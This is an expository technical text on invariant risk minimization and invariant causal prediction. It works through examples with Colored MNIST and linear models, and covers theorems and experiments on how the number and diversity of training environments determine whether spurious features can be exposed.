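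The same reasoning applies to a correlate X₂ whose link to Y did not vary in training. In one possible world, X₂ follows Y by a permanent law. In another, the link breaks after training. The training data are identical, so any algorithm returns the same predictor in both. If that predictor relies on X₂, it fails in the second world, and if it ignores X₂, it loses accuracy in the first for no benefit. We can tell which world we are in only by knowing how X₂ comes about.

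One more environment will usually expose a cancellation, but no number of additional environments will expose an unvaried correlate if they all leave its mechanism unchanged.

### How far a few environments can reach

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* examines what the assumption requires of the target environments. It describes each environment by a value θ of one or more parameters. The target environments are all values of θ within some range, and the training environments are a selection of those values.

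A natural first guess is that the distribution should change continuously as the dials turn, without jumps. The paper's Proposition 7 shows that this is not enough. The proof uses a stripped-down version of Colored MNIST in which the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and so are two input bits, shape and colour. Each bit disagrees with the label at its own error rate, and a single dial controls both rates:

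| Dial θ | Error rate of shape | Error rate of colour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to ¼ | stays at 0.1 | rises from 0 to 0.3 |
| ¼ to 1 | rises from 0.1 to 1 | stays at 0.3 |

Suppose the training data cover every setting below ¼, which makes infinitely many environments. The rule "predict 0.8 times the shape bit" is invariant across all of them, with a mean squared error of 0.36. Beyond ¼ it starts to fail. At θ = 7/12 shape carries no information about the label, and near θ = 1 it almost always has the wrong sign. The rule's error then approaches 3.24, whereas always predicting zero would give an error of 1. Shape looked trustworthy in training because its relation to the label changes only above ¼.

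Proposition 8 shows that, under a stronger condition, the faithfulness assumption is true for almost all choices of two or more training environments. Every probability in the model must be an analytic function of the dials, which means that a power series gives its values near each setting. Polynomials, exponentials and sine waves are analytic. An analytic function that is constant on a short interval is constant over its whole connected range, so the shape error rate in the table, which stays flat and then rises, is not analytic. The proposition also requires that the inputs and labels have finitely many possible values and that the dials range over a connected open set.

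The proof is short. With finitely many inputs, a representation can only sort them into groups, and the classifier then makes one prediction for each group. Under squared error, the best prediction for a group S at setting θ is its average label, n_S(θ)/d_S(θ). Here d_S is the probability of the group and n_S is its contribution to the overall average of the label. Two training settings θ₁ and θ₂ are misleading if some group's average changes over the full range but happens to be the same at both of them:

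n_S(θ₁) · d_S(θ₂) = n_S(θ₂) · d_S(θ₁).

The difference between the two sides is an analytic function of the pair (θ₁, θ₂), and it is nonzero somewhere because the group's average does change. The zeros of such a function have zero volume, just as a curve in a square has zero area. The same is true of the pairs at which a group has probability zero. There are finitely many groups, so all the misleading pairs together have zero volume.

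If only the colour error rate varies, for example, there are 15 possible groups of the four inputs. The average label stays constant in five of these groups, and using those five never makes a prediction depend on colour. So any two different colour error rates are enough to rule out colour.

### What "almost all" leaves out

Proposition 8 seems to say that two environments nearly always suffice, but its exceptions include the case that matters most here, in which both training environments have the same colour error rate. If both error rates in the two-bit model can vary, each environment is a point in a square, and a pair of environments is a point in a four-dimensional space. The pairs with equal colour error rates form a three-dimensional slice of that space, which has no volume, so "almost all" does not cover them. For these pairs, a rule based on colour is invariant in training but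 not over the whole square. The training environments in the table above have the same problem with shape instead of colour, since all of them have a shape error rate of 0.1.

Environments drawn at random from a continuous range would land on the slice with probability zero, but nobody collects data that way. Ten hospitals that bought the same scanner may share exactly the same artefact. Even when the error rates do differ, the difference can satisfy the theorem and still be too small to detect in a data set of realistic size.

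The result is also weaker for the problems that IRM was designed for. With infinitely many possible inputs, the paper's proof requires training settings that fill a region with positive volume, and therefore infinitely many environments. The paper leaves open whether a finite number could be enough. The proof has the same requirement, even with finitely many possible inputs, when it uses the weaker invariance test behind IRMv1. There are finitely many possible digital photographs, but they can be grouped in so many ways that some unstable groups will nearly match in any two environments.

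The analytic condition is also hard to justify outside physics. Analytic functions have no corners or jumps, but a hospital that replaces its scanner or a country that changes its farming subsidies can produce either. Proposition 8 thus bases the faithfulness assumption on another assumption about unobserved environments.

### The case for trusting invariance

Despite these limits, stability can be strong evidence, and scientists rely on it constantly. Using Newton as an example, Arjovsky and colleagues write that if an apple and the planets obey the same equations, "chances are that gravitation is a ...". Lopez-Paz argues more generally that we should judge the truth of a statement by its invariance across circumstances instead of its probability under one distribution.

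His main example is a language model trained on text that repeatedly gives Berlin as the capital of France. The model will then answer Berlin, because its training rewards probable text. A person would want to hear the claim from the radio, friends, newspapers, encyclopedias and teachers, and would dismiss it if only the largest source made it. On this view, the statement that Paris is the capital is common because it is true, and we recognise that it is true because different channels agree on it.

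Lopez-Paz draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick, who defined an objective fact as one that is invariant under all admissible transformations, meaning all relevant changes of viewpoint or condition. In special relativity, for instance, an object's length depends on the observer's motion, but the spacetime interval, which combines distance and time, does not, and physicists treat it as more fundamental. An invariant can also remain when a theory is replaced. Fresnel derived his equations for reflected and refracted light from a theory of the ether, which physicists later abandoned, but Maxwell's theory yields the same equations.

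The argument is strongest when the training environments differ in many ways that could have broken the relation. Let q be the probability that a relation which does not hold everywhere would still look stable in these environments. A relation that does hold everywhere is certain to look stable, so by Bayes' rule, observing stability multiplies the odds that the relation holds everywhere by 1/q. The evidence is strong when q is small, which means the environments would probably have disturbed a spurious relation. If nothing in them could have disturbed it, q is 1 and the odds do not change, however many environments there are.

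Newton's laws illustrate both cases. Apples and planets follow the same laws despite enormous differences in mass, size and distance, which was excellent evidence that the laws don't depend on those differences. But they all move slowly compared with light, so two centuries of successful predictions gave little evidence about whether the laws would hold at much higher speeds. Lopez-Paz quotes Nozick's remark that Newtonian theory is false but predicts well in domains where it matches relativity.

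Lopez-Paz accepts that the definition is incomplete until someone specifies the admissible transformations, and that there is no general recipe for choosing them. Nozick thought that scientists discover them step by step, along with the facts. This is a reasonable description of how science corrects itself over time, but it doesn't help with a model that goes into use next month, before the correction has been made.

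### An error that every source repeats

The Berlin example depends on the sources being independent. If the newspapers, encyclopedias and teachers all took their information from one faulty almanac, the claim would be the same in every channel and would pass the test. Their agreement would show only that they had copied the almanac correctly.

This problem affects a procedure that Lopez-Paz proposes for language models. The model first lists perspectives that might change the answer to a question. It then answers from each perspective and keeps what the answers have in common. For a set of symptoms, the perspectives might be those of a rheumatologist, a hematologist and an endocrinologist. An optional last step trains the model on the common answer.

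If the whole training corpus gave Berlin as the capital of France, the model would presumably output Berlin whether prompted to answer as a historian, a diplomat or a tour guide. The procedure would return the error as the invariant answer, and the optional training step would reinforce it. Lopez-Paz concedes that the contexts of a single model can expose the effects of framing but not errors shared across its entire corpus. Finding those errors requires other models, retrieval of outside documents, or experiments.

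Other models and documents help only to the extent that they do not derive from the same faulty source. An experiment can do more, because the experimenter can change the suspected mechanism. In the causal graph, this change adds the arrow from E to X₂ that was missing in the training environments.

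## Two worked cases in which the spurious feature never varies

IRM keeps a spurious feature when the feature's relation to the label is the same in every training environment. Two examples small enough to solve by hand show how this happens and how much it harms predictions. One is a classification problem based on Colored MNIST, and the other is a regression problem similar to the three-variable example.

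### Case 1: digits with a stable colour

This case uses the two-bit version of Colored MNIST from *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* The label Y is generated first, and the bits X₁ (the digit's shape) and X₂ (its colour) copy it with independent errors of probability α and β respectively. An environment is a pair (α, β). The loss is ½(f − Y)², where f is the prediction. The paper analyses environments with different values of β. The figures below are new calculations for two training environments that both have α = 0.25 and β = 0.1.

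Under squared error, the best prediction is the average label given the two bits. If the bits agree, either both are right, with probability 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, or both are wrong, with probability 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. The average label then has the same sign as both bits and size (0.675 − 0.025)/0.7, or about 0.93. If they disagree, either only the colour is right, with probability 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, or only the digit is right, with probability 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075. The average label then has the same sign as the colour bit and size (0.225 − 0.075)/0.3 = 0.5. The best prediction therefore always has the sign of the colour bit, and the digit affects only its size.

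Both environments have the same distribution, so this prediction is optimal in each, and the representation that keeps both bits satisfies IRM's constraint. For this loss, the derivative in the IRMv1 penalty is E[f²] − E[fY]. Both terms equal 0.679, so the penalty is zero for every λ. The rule is also the ERM solution, so no other rule has a lower training loss, and IRM returns it.

The table compares this rule with three others that also pass the invariance test in training. In the target environment, colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time and the digit still disagrees 25% of the time.

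| Rule | Training loss | Target loss | Training accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% (guessing) | 50% (guessing) |
| Digit alone (±0.5) | 0.375 | 0.375 | 75% | 75% |
| Colour alone (±0.8) | 0.18 | 1.46 | 90% | 10% |
| Both bits (±0.93 or ±0.5) | 0.161 | 1.18 | 90% | 10% |

In the target environment, the rule that IRM chooses does worse than a rule that ignores the input. The digit rule passed the same test, but its training loss was more than twice as high.

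### What a small difference in colour would have changed

Suppose instead that colour disagrees with the label 10% of the time in one training environment and 20% in the other. When the bits agree, the best prediction is 0.93 in the first environment and 0.85 in the second. When they disagree, it is 0.5 in the first and 0.14 in the second. No single classifier that uses both bits, or colour alone, is therefore optimal in both environments. Only the digit rule and the rule that always predicts zero remain, so IRM chooses the digit rule, which has a loss of 0.375 in every environment. ERM still follows colour and has a loss of 0.985 in the target environment. The ten-point difference between the training environments raises IRM's target accuracy from 10% to 75%.

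Grunenwald and colleagues obtained a similar contrast with real text. They trained classifiers to tell two professions apart from short biographies, with gender as the spurious feature. In one training environment, 99% of the people had the gender typical of their profession, and in the other 80% did. The test data reversed the association completely. Over ten pairs of professions, ERM averaged 43.4% accuracy and IRMv1 78.8%, and IRMv1 did better on every pair. But the team could make the environments differ in this way only because the biographies came with gender labels, so somebody had already identified the feature to vary.

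The two environments in case 1 are samples from one distribution, but making them differ only in their share of high digits doesn't help. We can draw the digit first, flip its sign with probability 0.25 to get the label, and then flip the label with probability 0.1 to get the colour. With equal numbers of high and low digits, this gives the same distribution as before. If high digits instead make up 50% of one environment and 80% of the other, the share of positive labels is 50% in the first and 65% in the second, a difference that anyone comparing the data sets would notice. The best prediction from both bits is still 0.93 or 0.5, because neither the label noise nor the colouring has changed, and IRM still returns the rule that follows colour.

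IRM can even do worse than ERM when the digit's reliability varies across environments and colour's does not. Suppose careless annotators make the digit disagree with the label 20% of the time in one environment and 30% in the other, while colour disagrees 10% of the time in both. Exact IRM then discards the digit because it looks unstable, and predicts from colour alone. When colour reverses and the digit disagrees 25% of the time, IRM's loss is 1.46, compared with 1.18 for ERM, which still gets some benefit from the digit. This setting also violates IRM's requirement that the relation worth keeping be stable, but one cannot tell from the training data which feature to keep.

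### Case 2: a linear model whose environments differ

The regression example has the same three variables as before:

X₁ ← Gaussian(0, s²)

Y ← X₁ + Gaussian(0, 1)

X₂ ← Y + Gaussian(0, 1)

The training environments differ only in s², the variance of X₁, which is 1 in one and 4 in the other.

As in the earlier example, the best prediction from both inputs is X₁ plus an estimate of the noise in Y. The two noise terms have the same variance here, so the estimate is half of X₂ − X₁, and the prediction is (X₁ + X₂)/2. Its error, half the difference between the two noise terms, has variance 0.5. None of this depends on s², so the rule is optimal in both environments.

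To find all the linear rules that pass the test behind IRMv1, write a rule as aX₁ + bX₂ and let c = a + b. The condition in an environment is

s²(c² − c) + 2b² − b = 0.

It can hold for two values of s² only if c² − c and 2b² − b are both zero. So c is 0 or 1, b is 0 or ½, and exactly four rules pass. The table gives their mean squared errors, without the factor of one half used in case 1. The last column shows what happens if X₂ later shifts by 10, perhaps because someone recalibrated an instrument, while s² is 1.

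| Rule | Error at s² = 1 | Error at s² = 4 | Error after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| (X₂ − X₁)/2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 26.5 |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (X₁ + X₂)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25.5 |

IRM chooses the last rule because its total training error is 1, compared with 2 for X₁ alone. After the shift, its predictions are too high by 5 on average, which adds 25 to the error. The error after a shift of d is 0.5 + d²/4, so a shift of more than about 1.41 is enough to make X₁ alone the better rule.

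A hundred different values of s² would leave the same four rules, since each of them passes at every s².

A change in the noise of X₂ would have revealed X₂ as spurious. If that noise has variance 1 in the first environment and 3 in the second, the best weight on X₂ is ½ in the first and ¼ in the second. The only linear rules that pass are then X₁ and 0, and IRM selects X₁. In general, the best weight on X₂ is v/(v + u), where v is the variance of the noise in Y and u is the variance of the noise in X₂. The original example from Arjovsky and colleagues kept u at 1 but changed v from 10 to 20. This changed the weight and so revealed X₂ as spurious, even though the equation for X₂ stayed the same. If v and u had both doubled, the weight would have stayed the same and X₂ would have passed.

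### The same data with the arrow reversed

The shift in the table harms the rule that uses X₂ because X₂ is an effect of Y. The training data do not establish that it is. Consider a second system in which X₂ is a cause of Y:

X₁ ← Gaussian(0, s²)

X₂ ← X₁ + Gaussian(0, 2)

Y ← (X₁ + X₂)/2 + Gaussian(0, ½)

This system produces exactly the same joint distribution as the first, at every value of s². In both, Y − X₁ has variance 1, X₂ − X₁ has variance 2, and the covariance between these two differences is 1. No method could tell the two systems apart from the training environments, but they respond in opposite ways when X₂ shifts by 10:

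| Error after the shift | Predict (X₁ + X₂)/2 | Predict X₁ |
|---|---|---|
| X₂ is an effect of Y | 25.5 | 1 |
| X₂ is a cause of Y | 0.5 | 26 |

If X₂ is a cause, shifting it by 10 moves Y by 5. The rule that uses X₂ predicts this change, while the rule that ignores X₂ misses it. IRM's choice is therefore defensible, since dropping every doubtful feature would fail just as badly in the second system. The faithfulness assumption amounts to choosing the left-hand column without knowing whether X₂ is a cause.

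### What ICP reports on the same data

ICP avoids this bet by reporting only what all the surviving explanations have in common. Peters and colleagues give two tests for the linear case. One fits a regression on all environments but one and checks whether its errors on the environment left out are larger than chance would explain. The other is faster, and the whole procedure with it runs as follows:

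1. Take a set of inputs, starting with the empty set, and regress Y on it using the pooled data.
2. Compare the mean and the variance of the regression errors in each environment with those in the rest of the data. Reject the set if either differs significantly.
3. Repeat this for every other set of inputs.
4. Report the inputs that belong to every set that was not rejected.

For case 2 with unlimited data, the results are:

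| Inputs | Best weights at s² = 1 and 4 | Error variance at s² = 1 and 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 2 and 5 | reject |
| X₁ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | accept |
| X₂ | 0.67 and 0.83 | 0.67 and 0.83 | reject |
| X₁ and X₂ | ½, ½ in both | 0.5 and 0.5 | accept |

The accepted sets are {X₁} and {X₁, X₂}, and ICP reports their intersection, {X₁}. This is correct in both of the systems above, because X₁ is a direct cause of Y in each. ICP leaves out X₂ because one of the accepted sets does not contain it, which does not show that X₂ is spurious.

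In case 1 the input is binary, so ICP needs the more general version of its test, which checks whether the whole distribution of Y given the chosen inputs is the same in every environment. The environments are identical, so all four sets of inputs pass, including the empty set. Their intersection is empty, so ICP returns no causes. This is correct if the label comes first and determines the digit, as in the two-bit model, because neither bit causes the label. If the digit comes first, ICP has missed a cause, but the data are the same in either order. In the version with 50% and 80% high digits, the empty set and {X₂} fail, and ICP returns the digit. IRM uses the accepted rule with the lowest error, so it relies on colour in all of these versions.

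ICP reports only direct causes whenever it accepts the true set of them, so its guarantee depends only on the test of that set. Mistakes about other sets can then shorten or lengthen the output but cannot add a variable that isn't a direct cause, so ICP needs no correction for the number of sets it tests. A coincidental cancellation, which causal faithfulness would rule out, can only add another accepted set, and this can only shorten the output. The guarantee does require that no environment acts on Y itself and, in its basic form, that no hidden variable influences both Y and its observed causes.

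According to Patel's *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026), when the environments are informative enough, the sets that pass are exactly those that contain every direct cause of Y and none of its descendants, meaning variables that Y influences directly or indirectly. This requires that leaving out a direct cause always makes the relation vary, and that including a descendant always does too. Patel calls the second condition descendant activation. It holds if, for each descendant, some environment changes a mechanism on the path from Y to that descendant. Case 2 violates descendant activation, so {X₁, X₂} passes although X₂ is a descendant, which undermines IRM's choice but not ICP's guarantee.

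### What ICP's caution costs

ICP can return nothing even when the environments expose the spurious feature. When colour disagrees with the label 10% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other, IRM finds the digit rule. ICP still returns nothing, because positive and negative labels are equally common in both environments and so the empty set passes its invariance test. *Invariant Ancestry Search* (Mogensen, Thams and Peters, 2022) gives a formula for what ICP returns with unlimited data, assuming causal faithfulness and no hidden variables. ICP returns a direct cause of Y only if the environments act on that cause, or if it directly influences another direct or indirect cause of Y on which they act. Changing the colouring acts only on an effect of Y, so it adds nothing to ICP's output.

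The reported set also isn't safe to use for prediction. In case 2, a predictor built from {X₁} has an error of 26 after the shift if X₂ is a cause. The guarantee covers only the claim that X₁ is a cause, so the set may leave out another cause that matters.

ICP also needs a lot of data to identify any causes. In case 2, it rejects {X₂} only because the error variance of the regression on X₂ differs between the environments. With the faster test, which fits one regression to the pooled data, the two variances are 0.70 and 0.85. By a standard approximation, an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% level requires about 1,200 examples from each environment. With much less data, {X₂} usually passes along with {X₁}, and ICP returns the empty set because the two sets have no variable in common.

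Patel observed the same behaviour in simulations with 1,000 inputs, four of them direct causes, and five environments. With 500 samples, a version of ICP that does not assume linearity accepted so many wrong sets that the intersection of the accepted sets was empty. With 2,000 samples, it found 41% of the causes and the original linear ICP found 50%, and neither reported any false causes. When Patel stopped the environments from acting on the causes, ICP reported almost no variables rather than many wrong ones. The percentages are rough because each setting had only eight simulated systems.

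The guarantee also depends on how reliable the test is. Patel tried two natural test designs for nonlinear data that should have rejected the true causes 5% of the time. In linear simulations, one rejected them 49% of the time and the other always did. Large differences between environments make invariance informative, but they also make it harder to compare similar inputs across environments, because the inputs in one may hardly overlap with those in another.

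ICP also has to search through sets of inputs, and with d inputs there are 2ᵈ sets to test. Peters and colleagues applied it to records of 4,739 American school pupils, treating those who lived near a four-year college as one environment and those who lived farther away as another. Thirteen attributes made 8,192 sets, of which 1,565 passed. Only two attributes clearly affected whether a pupil later earned a degree: the score on an achievement test, and whether the father had a college degree. Thirty attributes would make more than a billion sets. ICP can stop early if the empty set passes, but otherwise it needs a limit on set size or a preliminary selection of inputs.

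A search that adds one variable at a time can miss true causes. In a simulation in *sHAIL-Causal* (2026), a set with one of two true causes scored slightly worse on invariance than the empty set (0.1663 against 0.1617, where lower is better). A search that accepts a variable only if it improves the score would reject that cause at the first step, even though it belongs in the correct set.

A yeast study suggests how many effects ICP can miss in practice. The data measured the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 normal samples and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. Peters and colleagues used the normal samples as one environment and the altered strains as the other, and held back some of the altered strains to check the results. ICP identified eight pairs in which one gene appeared to influence another. Six of the eight were correct by the study's criterion, whereas random guesses would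 be correct 9.2% of the time. At that rate, several hundred thousand pairs would meet the criterion, although many of those effects must be indirect and ICP is designed to find only direct ones.

Mogensen and colleagues applied a relaxed version of the intersection rule to the same data. Their method reports every variable in any accepted set that contains no smaller accepted set, which gives indirect causes as well as direct ones. It returned 23 pairs, of which seven were correct, while ICP returned eight, of which six were correct.

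## Checking whether the environments can expose a spurious feature

The two worked cases each had one spurious feature, so a single difference between the environments was enough to expose it. Real data have many spurious features, and IRM can combine them so that their changes across environments offset each other. Checking the environments therefore has to start with working out how many are needed to rule out all such combinations.

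### Counting environments in a linear model

Arjovsky and colleagues answered this for linear models in their Theorem 9. They assume that the label is a linear function of some hidden stable variables plus noise ε, and that the d observed inputs are a linear mixture of those variables and others, which may be correlated with the noise. A representation Φ of rank r keeps r independent combinations of the inputs. If Φ elicits an invariant predictor across the training environments, the theorem guarantees that this predictor is invariant across all target environments, provided that the training environments lie in linear general position. This means that there are more than

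d − r + d/r

of them and that, for every nonzero vector x, the vectors

E[XᵉXᵉᵀ]x − E[Xᵉεᵉ],

one from each training environment, span more than d − r dimensions.

The vector in the second requirement is half the gradient of the squared error in environment e for a predictor whose weights differ from the right ones by x. Invariance requires Φ to map all these gradients to zero, but the vectors that Φ maps to zero fill only d − r dimensions. If the gradients span more dimensions than that whenever x is nonzero, Φ can't map them all to zero unless the weights are right. Each new environment in general position removes one degree of freedom from the wrong solutions.

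With 100 inputs, the theorem requires 53 environments for a representation that keeps 50 combinations of those inputs, and 200 for one that keeps a single combination. For photographs with 100,000 inputs and a representation with 1,000 features, it requires more than 99,000. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic and note that two environments were often enough in their experiments. In the three-variable example, the theorem requires at least four environments if Φ keeps one feature, but two were enough to identify the causal rule.

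Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found a smaller threshold that depends on the number of spurious features instead of the number of inputs. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1. The invariant features are Gaussian with mean y·μ and a fixed variance. The spurious features are Gaussian too, with mean y·μₑ and variance σₑ², both of which change with the environment. The inputs are a linear mixture of all these features, and data are unlimited. Let s be the number of spurious features and E the number of training environments. Their Theorem 5.1 has two parts:

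- If E > s, every linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint ignores the spurious features, apart from degenerate cases.
- If E ≤ s and the vectors μₑ are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features, and has a lower risk than the best predictor built from the invariant features.

In the second case, IRM returns a predictor that relies on spurious features even if it solves its optimization problem exactly. The theorem may also explain why two environments were enough for Colored MNIST, since colour is a single spurious dimension regardless of how many pixels encode it.

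### A combination that hides the changes

The proof of the second part constructs the misleading representation from a weighted sum of the spurious features, chosen so that the ratio of its mean to its variance is the same in every environment. The best weight for separating two Gaussian groups with means +m and −m and variance v is 2m/v. This weight is therefore the same in every environment, even though the distribution of the sum is not.

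Here is an example with two spurious features and two environments. The means are for positive labels, and the means for negative labels have the opposite sign.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each feature | 1 | 2 |
| Mean of first feature | 1 | 0 |
| Mean of second feature | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Mean of 0.6 × first + 0.8 × second | 1 | 2 |
| Best weight on first feature alone | 2 | 0 |
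| Best weight on second feature alone | 1 | 2.5 |
| Best weight on the combination | 2 | 2 |

IRM would reject either feature on its own because it is unstable, but it accepts the combination. Finding the weights 0.6 and 0.8 means solving one linear equation per environment, with one unknown per spurious feature, so a solution exists as long as the environments don't outnumber the features. If we added a third environment with both means at 1 and variance 1, IRM would reject this combination too, because its best weight there is 2.8.

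A predictor that uses only spurious features can even outperform one that uses only the invariant features. By Theorem 5.3, when labels are balanced, this happens in every environment where the combination of spurious features has a larger ratio of mean to standard deviation than the invariant features do. Suppose the only invariant feature has mean 0.5 and variance 1, so it predicts the label correctly 69% of the time. The combination in the table is right 84% of the time in the first environment and 92% in the second. If its relation to the label later reverses, it is right only 16% and 8% of the time. In simulations by Rosenfeld and colleagues, the condition for outperforming the invariant features typically held until the number of environments was close to the number of spurious features minus the number of invariant ones.

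The threshold in the first part of the theorem seems to be one environment too low when the noise levels differ. The proof assumes a condition on the variances that exactly s + 1 environments can never meet. For example, an invariant feature could have mean 0.5 and variance 1 in both of two environments, while a spurious feature has mean 1.5 and variance 1 in the first and mean 3.5 and variance 3 in the second. Their sum then has mean 2 and variance 2 in the first environment, and mean 4 and variance 4 in the second. The best weight on the sum is therefore 2 in both environments, and the sum predicts far better than the invariant feature, even though there are two environments and only one spurious feature. A third environment would rule this out, except by coincidence.

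Rosenfeld and colleagues also ran IRM on data from their model, with three invariant and six spurious features. The invariant features alone gave 71.9% accuracy, and the spurious ones gave 99.8% as long as their relation to the label held. With up to six environments, IRM usually performed like ERM and failed when the team reversed the spurious features' relation to the label. With more than six, it came close to the best invariant predictor. Training often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the team tuned λ and the learning rate carefully, so these results reflect favourable conditions.

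Other work suggests that the count is not specific to one proof. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) studies predictors whose stated probabilities match the observed frequencies in every environment. For a similar linear model, its result also requires roughly as many environments as spurious features. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) needs far fewer environments, a number that grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious features. But it uses a different algorithm and an extra assumption about how the spurious features vary together, and that assumption does not give IRM the same guarantee.

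In a talk on their paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues said that having more environments than spurious dimensions "seems unachievable in practice". This is probably right for photographs, where background, lighting, season, camera and framing can each vary in several ways, but it is less clear for a table of twenty laboratory measurements. The next section covers a more discouraging result that they prove for nonlinear data.

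### Why the differences matter more than the number

The number of environments can be misleading because some may add nothing new. Ten hospitals with the same scanner, for example, reveal no more about the scanner than one does. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how far apart the environments are.

Their separation parameter γ works as follows. Take examples that have the same values x of the invariant features, and compute the average of spurious feature j among them in each environment. Let Δⱼ(x) be the difference between the largest and the smallest of these averages. Then

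γ = √ E[ maxⱼ Δⱼ(x)² ],

where the expectation runs over x. For the photographs, γ is large if animals of the same shape stand against much greener backgrounds in one country than in another.

But γ depends on the single feature that varies most, so it can be large while other features do not vary at all. To cover all directions, Zhou and colleagues use a model in which the spurious features are μₑY plus noise, with a separate vector μₑ for each environment. They define the environment-difference matrix

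F = Σ (μₑ − μₑ′)(μₑ − μₑ′)ᵀ,

summed over all pairs of environments. If the rank of F equals the number of spurious dimensions, the data identify the invariant features, apart from coincidental cancellations. (They require the whole distribution of the label given the features to be stable, which is stricter than IRM's condition on averages.) The rank of F is at most the number of environments minus one, so the condition again requires more environments than spurious dimensions.

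The following table compares three sets of three environments with two spurious features. Each pair of numbers is μₑ, which measures how strongly the two features follow the label.

| Strengths in the three environments | Range of each feature | γ | Rank of F | Smallest eigenvalue of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5), (0.1, 0.5) | 0.8 and 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.7), (0.5, 0.3), (0.1, −0.1) | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
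| (0.9, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.1) | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.16 |

In the first row, the second feature never varies. The problem in the second row is easier to miss, because both features vary a lot but always together. The first feature minus the second has a strength of 0.2 in all three environments, so a predictor can use this difference and still look invariant. The environments in the last row have half the γ, but they expose both features and every combination of them.

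Zhou and colleagues prove that if μₑ is the same in all environments, no amount of data is enough to identify the invariant features. This is almost obvious in their model, because nothing else differs between environments, so the environments are identical. Case 2 in the previous section shows that the same failure can occur even when the environments differ greatly in some other way.

Between no diversity and plenty, γ determines how much data is necessary. Suppose that there are d features, k of them invariant, and that the smallest eigenvalue of F is at least a fixed fraction of γ². The critical number of examples per environment is then

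n* = C · k(d − k) / (E γ²),

where C depends on the noise and the covariances. Well below n*, every method has a large error in the worst case. Well above it, some method has an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/(nEγ²). Halving γ therefore quadruples the data required, and going from 0.6 to 0.1 multiplies it by 36. The number of environments appears only in the product nE, which is the total number of examples. Once the environments cover every direction, ten with 500 examples each are worth no more than five with 1,000, for the same γ. The result holds for linear Gaussian data, and Zhou and colleagues assume rather than derive some of the regularity that the proof needs.

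Very similar training environments also weaken IRMv1 directly, because the penalty can then stay small for a predictor that uses spurious features, as *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) points out. If the colour flip rates in Colored MNIST were 0.14 and 0.16 instead of 0.1 and 0.2, the penalty on a predictor that uses only colour would fall from 0.015 to 0.0006. λ would then have to exceed about 460, instead of 19, for the shape rule to have the lower total.

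Differences this small occur in benchmarks. In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) built two environments each from Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird, and CelebA, where gender is a misleading clue to hair colour. They put twice as many of the unusual combinations in one environment as in the other, but those combinations are so rare that the strength of the spurious correlation differed by less than two percentage points. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of label and spurious feature the model handles worst. On Waterbirds, IRM scored 78.5% and ERM scored 81.5%. On CelebA, IRM scored 75.4%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, and ERM scored 71.7%. Qiao and Low suggest that IRM had no clear advantage partly because the environments differed so little and partly because pretraining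 helps ERM too.

### Experiments with more and less diversity

Zhou and colleagues tested their theory on synthetic data, usually with 20 features, four of them invariant, and four environments. An algorithm had to pick out the invariant features, and its score was the share of its picks that were correct. When γ rose from 0.1 to 0.6, the score rose from 0.20 to 1.00. Picking four features at random would also score 0.20 on average, so at γ = 0.1 the environments did not help the algorithm find the invariant features. Raising the sample size from 200 to 2,000 improved the score from 0.70 to 1.00, and a tenfold better signal-to-noise ratio improved it from 0.75 to 0.93. These gains start from different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the factors, but they are consistent with the claim that diversity is a separate bottleneck.

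The results on images are harder to interpret. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Data set | ERM, low diversity | IRM, low diversity | ERM, high diversity | IRM, high diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 54 | 61 | 76 | 84 |
| CelebA | 76 | 82 | 89 | 90 |
| Waterbirds | 68 | 74 | 84 | 86 |

All the results improve with "high diversity", but the term has a different meaning for CelebA and Waterbirds, where Zhou and colleagues reduced the bias shared by all environments from 0.9 to 0. They say this is only a stand-in for γ. Weakening a shortcut helps any method, and ERM gained more than IRM, so IRM's lead shrank from six points to one on CelebA and from six to two on Waterbirds.

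On Colored MNIST, the team did vary the difference between the colour flip rates, from 0 to 0.8. A difference of 0.8 requires one rate to be at most 0.2 and the other at least 0.8. If the two environments are the same size, colour then matches the label in 40% to 60% of the pooled data, so even ERM gains little from using it. This probably explains much of the improvement. IRM's lead over ERM grew only from seven points to eight.

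### IRM's lead when the environments were identical

IRM's seven-point lead at γ = 0 is odd, because IRM and ERM should agree when the environments have the same distribution, as they do in case 1. The environments were identical by design, so a difference between them can't explain the lead.

The experiment by Zhou and colleagues differed from the original Colored MNIST. Label noise kept the greyscale model at 73% accuracy in the original, but theirs reached 93% with 2,000 training images, so their labels must have had much less noise. Colour must also have been a much less damaging shortcut, because ERM scored 82% on the test data at γ = 0, compared with 17% in the original.

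Qiao and Low offer a plausible explanation for the lead. IRMv1's penalty acts within each environment as well as between them. Once the model's score for an example's correct label passes a threshold, which is lower for larger λ, the penalty reverses the gradient and pushes the score back down. This makes it hard for a network to memorise individual examples with high confidence. This matters because a network that relies on a shortcut can reach zero training error by memorising the exceptions instead of learning the harder feature. In Qiao and Low's Colored MNIST experiment with 25% label noise, ERM memorised the noisy images during long training, but IRM largely did not.

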